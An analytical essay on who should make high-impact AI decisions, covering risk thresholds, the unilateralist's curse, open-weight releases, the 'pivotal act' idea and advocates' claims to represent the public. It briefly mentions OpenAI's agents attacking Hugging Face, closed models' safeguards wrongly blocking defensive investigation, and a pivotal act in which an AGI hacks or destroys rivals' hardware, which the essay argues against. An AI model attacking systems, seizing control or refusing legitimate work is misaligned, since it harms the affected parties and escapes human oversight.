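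Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. But scientists make value judgements before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas showed this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with studies of dioxin, a poison, in which pathologists had to say whether unclear slides of rat liver showed tumours. Counting the unclear slides as tumours could lead to needless regulation, while counting them as healthy could lead to people being poisoned. An evaluator faces the same kind of choice when scoring an AI model's partly completed break-in to a computer system as a success or a failure.

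Even a perfectly neutral probability would not settle whether to release an AI system, because the decision also depends on the sizes of the possible benefit and loss. Let *B* be the benefit if the release goes well, *C* the loss if it goes badly, and *p* the probability that it goes badly. The expected result is (1 − *p*)*B* − *pC*, which is positive only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*).

| Size of the loss *C* | Go ahead only if the risk is below | Expected result at a 2% risk |
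|---|---|---|
| 10 times *B* | 9.1% | gain of 0.78*B* |
| 100 times *B* | 1.0% | loss of 1.02*B* |

Two engineers can agree that the risk is 2% and agree on the formula, yet give opposite advice without either making a technical mistake. They differ over how bad the disaster would be compared with how good the success would be, and an engineering degree gives nobody special insight into that.

The formula is crude because it compares releasing now with never releasing. Suppose a year's study would cut the risk from 2% to 1%. The engineer who puts the loss at 10 times the benefit would release today, but should prefer to wait if the delay loses less than 11% of *B*. The formula also adds everyone's gains and losses together, even though shareholders might receive much of *B* while strangers bear most of *C*.

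### Whose values the study of existential risk contains

The size of *C* is especially contentious in the study of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its prospects. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, a paper they first circulated in 2021, argue that the field's most influential approach depends on values that few people share. They call it techno-utopian and trace it to three beliefs:

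- transhumanism, which sees value in people becoming something more than human;
- total utilitarianism, which tells people to maximise the total well-being in the universe;
- strong longtermism, which often puts effects on the far future ahead of effects on people alive now.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's well-known definition of existential catastrophe includes failing to reach technological maturity. By that definition, if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major inventions, the outcome would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

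These values can greatly change the answer. If only people alive today count, extinction would kill 8.1 billion people. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live if humanity never left Earth. Counting them makes *C* more than a million times larger, which reduces the acceptable risk almost to zero. But someone who expects advanced AI to give all those people far better lives must also increase *B*, and may then want to build it soon. Cremer and Kemp criticize Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which ranks AI as the greatest existential risk of the next century, for recommending research into safe AGI when it could have recommended delays, moratoriums or surveys of citizens. This criticism applies less to the field now that some AI safety groups campaign for a moratorium.

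Cremer and Kemp want experts to study how catastrophes happen separately from the ethical question of which futures are worth having, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies before anyone adopts them. Their evidence that techno-utopian values are rare is suggestive at best. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many people in the wider population would accept transhumanist ideas.

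A simpler limit on Cremer and Kemp's argument is that, as they acknowledge, nearly everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, whatever they believe about the distant future. Sharing Amodei's fear of a swarm of AI agents doesn't require unusual ethical views either. Cremer and Kemp's criticism is strongest where reducing a risk means giving up something else, such as privacy, medical progress or a freer economy.

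Commenters raised further objections to the paper in replies to Cremer (2021), *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. One thought that the paper covered too much, asserted more than it argued, and left out the case for speeding up protective technologies while slowing dangerous ones. The same commenter said it did not discuss how a democracy in which only living people vote would protect people not yet born. Another objected to its tolerance of a future without industry, in which nearly half of all children might die. The paper's authors replied that they had set out to list open questions, and that there was no peer-reviewed support for speeding up some technologies and slowing others in this way.

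The point about future people is the hardest to answer, because giving votes only to the living is also a value judgement. Another weakness, which the commenters could have raised, is that part of the paper's argument that democracies judge risks better comes from Hong, Page and Landemore, and so assumes that everyone ranks the outcomes the same way.

Cremer also wrote that senior scholars had tried to stop the paper for fear of offending funders. Several funders promptly replied that such criticism would not count against anyone. If the fear was still common, agreement within the field is weaker evidence than it looks, because some doubters will have kept quiet.

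### What a divided field can claim

Experts on advanced AI do not agree. Katja Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When researchers were asked when machines could fully take over every occupation, the combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

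Discussion does not seem to close such gaps. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to discuss their differences. The worried half, all specialists in the subject, gave a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records on world events, gave 0.12%, and neither side moved much towards the other.

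Both studies predate the systems of 2026, and the same people might give different numbers today. But there is little sign of agreement, and Amodei and Häggström still differ over whether development should stop.

By the formula above, the sceptics would go ahead unless the loss were more than about 830 times the benefit, while the worried group would refuse if it were more than 4 times. Averaging the two estimates does not help much, because the decision would then depend on which kind of average is used, a choice few voters would ever hear about. The ordinary average is about 10%, just above the 9.1% limit for a loss of 10 times the benefit, so the project would stop. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, is about 1.5%, so the project would go ahead.

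Outsiders should mostly defer to engineers on whether a network filter has a hole in it, because engineers can check and have often been right before. Nobody has a record of predicting how AI will affect humanity's survival, and experts are divided on the question. They still have some authority, and their disagreement isn't a reason to treat the risk as zero. If half the inspectors of a bridge gave it a one-in-five chance of collapsing, no sensible official would open it merely because the other half disagreed. Experts can justly demand a serious hearing and a published answer, but not the power to decide. Cairns, in *The WHO and the ‘Whose Values?’ Problem*, describes Zeynep Pamuk's proposal to hold such hearings in a "science court", where experts argue opposing positions before a jury of citizens.

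### Expert capture

Expert capture occurs when a group chosen for technical skill settles a decision that people with different values could make differently. Unlike regulatory capture, it does not require anyone to serve an industry. The experts may be sincere and may not notice that they have gone beyond their subject.

The World Health Organization (WHO) came close to pure expert rule in 2009. Its guidelines had said that a flu pandemic involves enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses. In May of that year, as a new swine flu spread, the WHO dropped those words. It later maintained that it had changed a description and not a definition. In June it declared a pandemic, which prompted governments to activate their emergency plans. The flu proved mild. The power to make the declaration belonged to the Director-General, who had selected the 15 experts on the advisory committee. The assembly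 of the WHO's 194 member states met that May but did not discuss what should count as a pandemic. As Cairns points out, somebody still had to weigh the dangers of doing too little against those of doing too much, and the public record does not show whose values they used.

Public votes on every scientific judgement would leave scientists little time for research, and Cairns does not recommend them. He compares the problem to the division of work between legislators and judges. The public, or its representatives, could decide what counts as a pandemic, and experts could then decide whether a particular virus qualifies. Britain has divided monetary policy in a similar way since 1997, with the government setting the inflation target and the Bank of England choosing the interest rate.

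For AI, a legislature could decide how much risk of which harms is tolerable, and technical staff could judge whether a model exceeds that limit. Legislators, rather than engineers, would then choose between the engineer who fears a loss of 10 times the benefit and the one who fears 100 times. This would work less well if companies with better information, or expert staff whom outside funders had placed in government, wrote the limit and legislators merely signed it. Setting a limit would also leave open who estimates the risk. If a law allowed a line of research only where the chance of catastrophe was below 1%, the sceptics in Rosenberg and Karger's study would approve it and the worried group would forbid it, so whoever appointed the estimators could still decide the outcome.

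## How one willing actor can decide for all

When several companies can each take a step alone, the company that thinks best of the step goes ahead, though nobody appointed it to estimate the risk, and everyone else lives with the result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a rich Australian landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859, partly to have something to hunt. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits ruined large areas of farmland.

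Greed can cause such disasters, but the curse can arise even when everyone involved wants what is best for all and is as likely to be too gloomy about a step as too hopeful. Economists call a similar problem at auctions the winner's curse. If the bidders' guesses about an object's worth are right on average, the highest bidder has probably guessed too high and will overpay.

### Five developers and one bad step

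Suppose that five developers are considering the same step. Its true value to the world is −1, so nobody should take it, but none of them knows this. Each developer estimates the value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and acts if its estimate is positive. A developer therefore acts wrongly only when its error is above 1, which happens 15.9% of the time.

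The chance that all five developers hold back is only 42.2% (0.841<sup>5</sup>), so the chance that at least one acts is 57.8%. With twenty developers, it rises to 96.8%. In general, if each of *N* actors mistakenly acts with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Repetition also raises the risk. If the five developers face three such steps in a row, the chance that someone takes at least one of them is 92.5%.

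The same five estimates would lead to much better decisions if the developers combined them. A majority vote would approve the bad step only 3.1% of the time, and averaging the estimates would reduce that to 1.3%. When anyone can act alone, the decision depends on the highest estimate, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows, while the average tends to get closer.

The problem also works in reverse, when any one developer can veto a step. If the step is worth +1, each developer wrongly wants to block it 15.9% of the time, and at least one does so 57.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr. The goddess of the underworld would have released him if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can likewise veto its resolutions.

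| Who decides | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of missing a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can act | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| One of them, named in advance | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| A majority of the five | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| The average of their estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Any one of the five can block | 0.01% | 57.8% |

People who fear a catastrophe far more than a delay may reasonably prefer the last row. But a law that required five agencies to approve every model separately would keep many useful models from the public, even if all five agencies were honest and competent. Campaigners for a worldwide pause face both problems, because a single developer can release a dangerous model and a single government can block a treaty that needs everyone's signature.

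### Shared errors, different values and the cost of waiting

Real developers hire one another's staff and run similar tests, so their errors are correlated, which weakens both the curse and its remedies. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, the chance that at least one of the five developers takes the bad step falls from 57.8% to about 41%, but the chance that averaging their estimates fails rises from 1.3% to 9.8%. If the errors are identical, every rule in the table has the same 15.9% error rate as a single developer.

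A bias that everyone shares is worse. If all five overrate the step by an extra 1, somebody takes it 96.9% of the time and a majority approves it half the time. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on a topic from the same guru. Their apparent consensus would reflect only the guru's judgement.

The arithmetic also depends on everyone wanting the same thing. If the five developers agree on the risk but, like the two engineers described earlier, disagree about how bad a disaster would be, the one least troubled by it releases the model. That developer's values then decide the outcome for everyone, and sharing test results would not help because the developers already agree on the risk. Commercial motives add another difficulty. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) mention in a note to *The Unilateralist's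 Curse*, the working paper behind their article, that a self-interested actor may judge its own interest correctly and still harm the common good.

In the simple model, holding back has a value of zero. If waiting instead has a value of −1.5, perhaps because people die without a medicine, taking a step worth −1 is better. The curse remains, though, because the developer with the highest estimate of the harm from waiting will move first.

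Consultation also takes time, and the delay can outweigh the benefit. If steps worth +1 and −1 are equally common, five developers average 0.21 per step when each acts alone and 0.47 when they decide by majority vote. Voting is therefore better if the delay lowers the average result by less than 0.26, about a quarter of the value of a good step. That leaves a fair amount of time for deciding on a release, but perhaps very little for responding to an attack already under way.

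Fear of a rival can give a developer a reason to build a dangerous system first. Suppose a developer thinks its own system would cause a disaster 6% of the time and its rival's would do so 10% of the time. If one of them is bound to build the system, going first seems to lower the chance of disaster by four percentage points, and that reduction matters more the worse the disaster would be. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this effect from a model of two competitors. The developers most afraid of catastrophe therefore have the most reason to race, provided they believe they are safer than their rivals. If a rival believes the same about itself, at least one of them is wrong.

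### Sharing estimates, voting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who care about the common good should become less willing to act or block alone, just enough to cancel the group's bias. The simplest way to do this is to share data and reasoning before anyone acts. Sharing fails if the parties don't know of one another, or if the information is dangerous, such as the recipe for a virus. It may also leave them as divided as the worried and sceptical forecasters described earlier, who barely changed their views after discussing AI risk.

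An actor can correct its own estimate without communicating with the others by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else has considered it and decided against it. In one worked case, the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to about 1. This correction requires a rough idea of how many others could act, and few people reason this way about a project they have spent years on.

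An actor can also keep their own opinion but defer to the group when acting. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias, though not that person's own errors. Laws and customs are a more plausible authority, and where none exist, people can create a procedure. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could settle the safety questions together. The moratorium held until a conference the next year at Asilomar, California, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Actors can also hold a majority vote or, if that is impossible, imagine one and follow the result they expect.

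Limiting the vote to those capable of taking the step is convenient, but it leaves out people who could have acquired the capability and decided that doing so was a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers would exclude everyone who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build. It would also exclude the millions who might bear the consequences, so it could solve the unilateralist's curse and still fail the all-affected principle. It is not obvious that a developer should have a vote if it intends to ignore the result.

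How much of this is necessary depends on whether anything can catch an individual's mistake before it takes effect. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the theory but thought that ordinary institutions often handle the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing despite some doubts, because later trials exist to catch side effects. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he put future AI in all three categories. Some developers now have their own release procedures, but a company that is too optimistic about its model may also be too optimistic about the tests it has designed.

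### Dissenters who were right

Deference would also have silenced some people who deserved a hearing. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most officials with clearance to read them presumably opposed a leak, so if Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among them, he would have kept quiet. In the 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Galileo, who under the principle should apparently have obeyed the Church, and admit that this is embarrassing for their argument.

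*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. According to the essay, conformity hardly needs more encouragement, because people already follow the crowd and institutions already punish dissent. Bostrom and colleagues reply that lone actors who succeeded may be easier to remember than those who failed. They also accept that if people used to be too deferential, the curse may have done some good by counteracting that deference. In that case, removing the curse without also reducing the deference could make matters worse.

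The historical cases differ in the consequences a mistake would have had. Semmelweis's colleagues could have stopped washing their hands if the practice had failed. Stanislav Petrov, another of the essay's heroes, was a Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a warning of incoming American missiles as a false alarm. His example supports letting one person stop an irreversible step, which is very different from letting one person take it. Tubman would have learned nothing about the common good from a vote that counted slaveholders but not the people they enslaved.

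Leaks are harder to judge. Ellsberg can say that the public should have had a vote on the Vietnam papers, since the war was fought in its name. *The Progressive*, an American magazine, used a similar argument when it pieced together the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in 1979. The editors believed secrecy let a small elite control nuclear policy, and accepted that their article might help other countries build the bomb. Both disclosures informed the public and neither could be undone, but the *Progressive* article also explained how a weapon worked.

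### Releasing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. The decision to publish fits the curse closely, because one developer can make it for everyone and nobody can reverse it. Even the 25 companies and other organisations that first signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter against restricting open-weight models, acknowledge that released weights are beyond the developer's control.

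Each developer makes this decision using its own judgment. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that developers have no shared standards, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reached much the same conclusion after comparing the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom. In July 2026, one Chinese company, Moonshot, alarmed the industry by releasing Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release prompted the industry's letter, while the Trump administration considered measures including sanctions on Chinese developers.

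None of this shows that releasing Kimi K3 was a mistake. One willing actor can also take a good step that others are too timid to take, and open weights have clear benefits. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards misidentified the work as another attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead. Open weights also let other users remove a model's safeguards.

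The harm from a single release also depends on what other people already have. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a lead of about six months would give the makers of closed models time to warn the public and prepare defences, if those models were themselves under control. Six months may be enough to repair much software, but it is too short for biological defence, which Amodei said would take several years at best in a statement Anthropic published in July.

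A national ban would do less than it appears to, because the unilateralist's curse also applies to countries. If each country sets its own rule, the most permissive one decides what everyone can download. Amodei opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, partly because criminals would ignore the ban. He wanted all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested before release, and accepted that this testing would have to be global, with China's agreement. Any major power could then undermine the scheme by refusing to join.

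### A single funder

When one foundation or donor supplies nearly all the money for a kind of work, it decides which projects exist (second row of the table). With five independent funders, a harmful project worth −1 needs only one of them to fund it, and at least one will do so 57.8% of the time. A sole funder will fund it only 15.9% of the time, but will also reject 15.9% of projects worth +1, nearly all of which would have found a backer among five.

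For ordinary research, several funders are probably better than one, since a failed project mostly wastes money. For work that could endanger outsiders, they would do well to consult one another before funding it. A sole funder avoids the unilateralist's curse, but its judgement is no better than the others', and it repeats its own bias in every grant. If it overrates its favourite kind of project by 1, it will fund half of the harmful ones whose true value is −1. Asking its grantees for advice may not correct this, because they share many of its assumptions and may hesitate to offend it. Cremer said some scholars of existential risk were hesitant to offend their funders.

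### One group to stop all the others

Some people who fear extinction from AI want a careful developer to decide for everyone before a reckless one does. They propose a "pivotal act", a single step large enough to change the world's course. In one version, the first group to build safe AGI would use it to shut down every other AGI project. The group might threaten competitors until they gave up, hack into their computers or destroy their chips with tiny robots.

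The AI researcher Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, set out the argument he had heard from dozens of people:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers take extreme care to align it with human values.
2. If the first group makes its AGI safe but lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

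Critch accepted the first two steps, except that he would say "the world" rather than "the group" lets the projects continue. He denied that the third follows. He argued that long before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to neutral, influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

He also thought the intention would do harm even if nobody carried it out. A company with such a plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and those people would struggle to work with other institutions or trust new colleagues. Competitors who heard of the plan would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. If the company got its powerful system, its staff would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

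Critch thought humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly if an AI system escaped control, but AGI developers should not be the ones planning to build them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a follow-up from June 2022, he suggested that many people and institutions could change the world's course together through several smaller acts. This would require more coordination but involve less extreme risk.

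Several readers doubted that such institutions would act. One replied that supporters of pivotal acts were more pessimistic about persuading governments, which is not a fallacy, and that "humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another questioned the second step, since a safe AGI might protect people through vaccines or deterrence without closing anyone's laboratory. Events in 2026 give some support to both Critch and the pessimists. Outsiders learned of alarming capabilities and Amodei asked for legislation, but Trump refused a slowdown.

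Even if the pessimists are right about governments, the unilateralist's curse is a strong reason not to leave the act to whichever developer feels ready. That developer would probably be the one most confident in its own system and most alarmed by everyone else's, and an error in either judgement could lead it to act. If its supposedly safe AGI were unsafe, the developer would have disabled the competitors best placed to notice. It would also have stopped every useful project along with the dangerous ones.

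A developer that judged the danger correctly would still need a right to act. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that legitimacy rules out unilateral solutions even when the actor could predict the consequences. Emergencies are the hardest case for this view. Most people would forgive a stranger who broke down a door to put out a fire, but the stranger leaves when the fire is out. A developer that carried out a pivotal act would have to keep preventing everyone else from building AGI for as long as other projects remained dangerous, with no obvious date for handing back the decision.

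## When advocates can claim to speak for others

Most advocates cannot carry out a high-impact AI choice themselves, so they ask a legislature, an agency or a company to do it. Many say that other people support the request, though few of those people chose the advocates to represent them. AI safety groups, which campaign for rules or limits meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, often say that the public is on their side. Groups that oppose new rules often say that they are defending jobs, consumers or the nation.

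### Representing people without an election

Voters authorise a member of parliament by electing her, and hold her accountable by threatening to remove her. Hanna Pitkin called this formalistic representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which still shapes the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains that she distinguished it from three other kinds. A descriptive representative resembles the people she represents, a symbolic one stands for them as a monarch stands for a country, and a substantive one acts in their interests. An unelected campaigner is usually neither authorised nor accountable, but may still serve other people's interests well.

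Elected politicians also speak for people who cannot vote for them. Jane Mansbridge called this surrogate representation in *Rethinking Representation* (2003). Barney Frank, an openly gay congressman from Massachusetts, saw himself as representing gay people throughout the United States. Those outside his district could give him money but could not vote him out. Mansbridge therefore judged surrogates as a group, not individually, by asking whether the whole legislature gave conflicting interests a voice roughly in proportion to the number of people who held them. If her standard were applied to advocates, a single group could acceptably represent only one side, but it would be unacceptable for one side to have nearly all the money.

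*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) shifts the focus of representation from elections to claims. A person or group makes a representative claim by saying that it speaks or acts for others, whether or not they chose it. The claimant also describes these people, for example as "hard-working families", and an audience may accept or dispute the description. The musician Bono once conceded that the Africans he spoke for had not asked him to, but said that he hoped they were glad, though he called it cheeky.

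In *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, Montanaro asked when claims to speak for others could be democratic, using Bono, Oxfam and Amnesty International as examples. Her answer depends on whether the people a claim affects are also the ones who give the claimant standing, by joining, donating or offering other support. When European donors pay a charity to speak for poor farmers abroad, the donors can stop paying, but the farmers may have no way to correct the charity. Choosing a representative who resembles the farmers is not enough to solve this, and Montanaro suggests that communities may care less about shared characteristics than about whether a representative talks with them and gets results.

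Advocates also help create the opinions they claim to represent. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* notes that when unelected representatives create their own constituency, nobody has authorised them beforehand. If they also shaped its views, its later agreement isn't independent evidence that they represented it faithfully. Montanaro, in *Self-Appointed Representation and Self-Determination*, is more hopeful, because people can learn what they think by accepting or rejecting a claim others make about them. To do that, they need to hear the claim, and preferably its opponents too.

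### Five tests

These accounts suggest five questions to ask of anyone who claims to speak for others.

1. Did those people authorise the claim, by voting, joining or in some other way?
2. Can they object, and will anyone hear them? Saward recommends a healthy scepticism that begins with what they themselves make of the claim.
3. Does the group disclose its funding and interests? A post for the Political Studies Association argues that a claim is better the more it tells the audience about its maker's intentions and view of the world.
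4. Does the claim fit their considered views, meaning what they think after hearing the case on both sides?
5. Does the group seek only to persuade whoever decides, or also to decide?

The answer to the last question determines how strictly to apply the others. Someone who writes to a newspaper about AI needs nobody's permission, but a group that can stop a model's release on its own has power over everyone who would have used it, so it needs something much closer to the authority of a government.

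Three kinds of advocate show how the tests work. PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of AGI. Its organising director, Felix De Simone, says in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a pause is broadly popular with Americans and that his group's job is to turn that popularity into action. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, describes protests, lobbying in Washington and workshops where members of the public write to their representatives.

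Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that wants lighter AI rules. Super PACs are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. According to Transformer, the network started with more than $100 million, and its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and opposes those who do not.

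For the third case, suppose that residents of a town oppose a data centre because they fear for their water supply and electricity bills.

| Test | PauseAI US | Leading the Future | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised? | By members and donors only | By donors only | By those who take part |
| Open to objection? | Yes in public, less so among members | Yes, but answering its advertisements costs money | Yes, at local meetings |
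| Funding and interests disclosed? | Aim is plain; it appeals publicly for donations | Super PACs must report donors, many of whom gain from light rules | Interest is plain; outside money may not be |
| Fits considered views? | Claims majority support for a pause | An election victory would not prove it | Neighbours can be asked |
| Persuade or decide? | Persuade | Help choose who decides | Persuade the council, which can refuse the site |

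PauseAI US welcomes people with any reason for concern, provided they agree with its solutions. That rule is sensible for a campaign, but it excludes people who would prefer licensing or safety tests to a pause. Membership growth would therefore be weak evidence of how the public ranks those options. Pollsters can, however, check De Simone's claim about the wider public.

Leading the Future has the widest gap between the people who authorise it and the people it affects. Its donors expect to benefit from lighter rules, while the possible harms would fall mostly on others. A voter may choose one of its candidates because of taxes or immigration, so a victory would not show that the district wants what the donors want. However, the law requires it to disclose more than most campaigning charities, which need not publish their donors' names.

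The residents have the best claim as long as they speak about their own town. Their claim weakens if they say they speak for everyone whom AI might harm, or if they ignore neighbours who want the construction jobs. They also have less power than they seem to, because a company that needs one site can move to the next town. The town most willing to have the building then decides for all the others whether it goes up, much as the most willing developer decides for everyone under the unilateralist's curse.

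### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a one-sentence statement that anyone could sign. Signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. FLI defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

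FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists an unusual mix of signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; an adviser to the Pope; evangelical leaders; and Prince Harry. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

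The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, April 2026) gives a total of over 133,000, and a later count on FLI's website is 134,015, or about one person in 60,000 worldwide. The signatures may vary in quality, because people could also sign through the campaigning site Eko. A forum user, plex (2025), thought in *Statement on Superintelligence* that Eko checked signatures less strictly and that FLI added them to the total.

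Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, made the boldest claim to speak for others. He said that no AI developer had asked humanity whether superintelligence was acceptable, but that FLI had, and humanity had said no. The only evidence Hardin mentions for this is a poll of Americans, which did not include the rest of humanity, and people who sign a petition are self-selected.

Even the signatories do not agree on what they signed. The press release calls it a prohibition, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter calls it a moratorium. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who signed, said it was neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense, but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. A legislator who wanted to do what all 134,015 signatories asked would not know whether to outlaw a line of research or write a safety standard.

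The condition about public support counts in the statement's favour because it leaves the final decision to the public, which none of the frontier developers has promised to do. But the signatories chose the default, which is that development stops before anyone has asked the public and stays stopped until someone, whom the statement does not name, decides that support is strong enough. Requiring scientific consensus would also give a divided field something close to a veto, and researchers' forecasts still differ widely.

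### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that AI company employees published in July, makes the narrower request that the US government support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wrote that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together.

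On 28 July, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list, which then held 1,134 signatures, to a page also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic staff supplied 533 of the signatures (47%), OpenAI staff 330, Google staff 191 and Meta staff 62. Google had fewer signatories than Anthropic although it employs far more people. Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267, were anonymous. The programmer Simon Willison later quoted a total of 1,324.

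Some of the bosses signed too, though the word "employees" may suggest a petition from workers to their bosses. Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Saachi Jain, who later explained OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A recruiter and a content producer also signed. The total therefore includes people who set the pace of development, researchers who see its results first, and colleagues who may know little more about it than a well-informed outsider.

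Signatories who added comments often held very different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government got involved.

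The letter drew broad support partly because of how it was worded. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi, who strongly supported the letter, admired how it separated preparing to intervene from intervening and avoided spelling out the full scale of the danger. He described it as about the best available trade-off between what a letter can contain and who will sign it. If so, comparing signature counts is nearly meaningless, since a vaguer text can attract more people without changing anyone's mind. People also can't vote against a petition, and the organisers did not publish how many employees had seen the letter and declined to sign.

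A signature is better evidence of concern when the signer risks something. Staff who sign a letter about dangers in their own industry may annoy their employer or reduce the value of their shares, so more than a thousand signatures do suggest real concern inside the companies. But the risk was probably low here. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, while Meta declined to comment. Altman even said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This does not mean the signatories were insincere, but readers who take the letter for an independent warning from staff should know about the companies' support.

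The Decoder reports that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives of frontier AI companies, but accepts donations from those companies' other employees. Its funders also include FLI and the Archewell Foundation, which Prince Harry and his wife founded. The two letters therefore share some backers, and a legislator should not count them as wholly separate signs of public feeling.

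The employees claimed less than Aguirre did. They acted mostly as witnesses, telling outsiders what they expected from their own work. A witness needs knowledge and candour more than authorisation. But they also wrote that "society at large" may need the option to buy time. On that point they had no more standing than anyone else, and they addressed only one government about a technology that affects every country.

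### Speaking for humanity's future

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, criticises the arithmetic behind strong longtermism, which multiplies a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future people. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter and that AI poses long-term risks. But they point out that any probability of extinction is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, unlike the measured frequency of heads in coin tosses.

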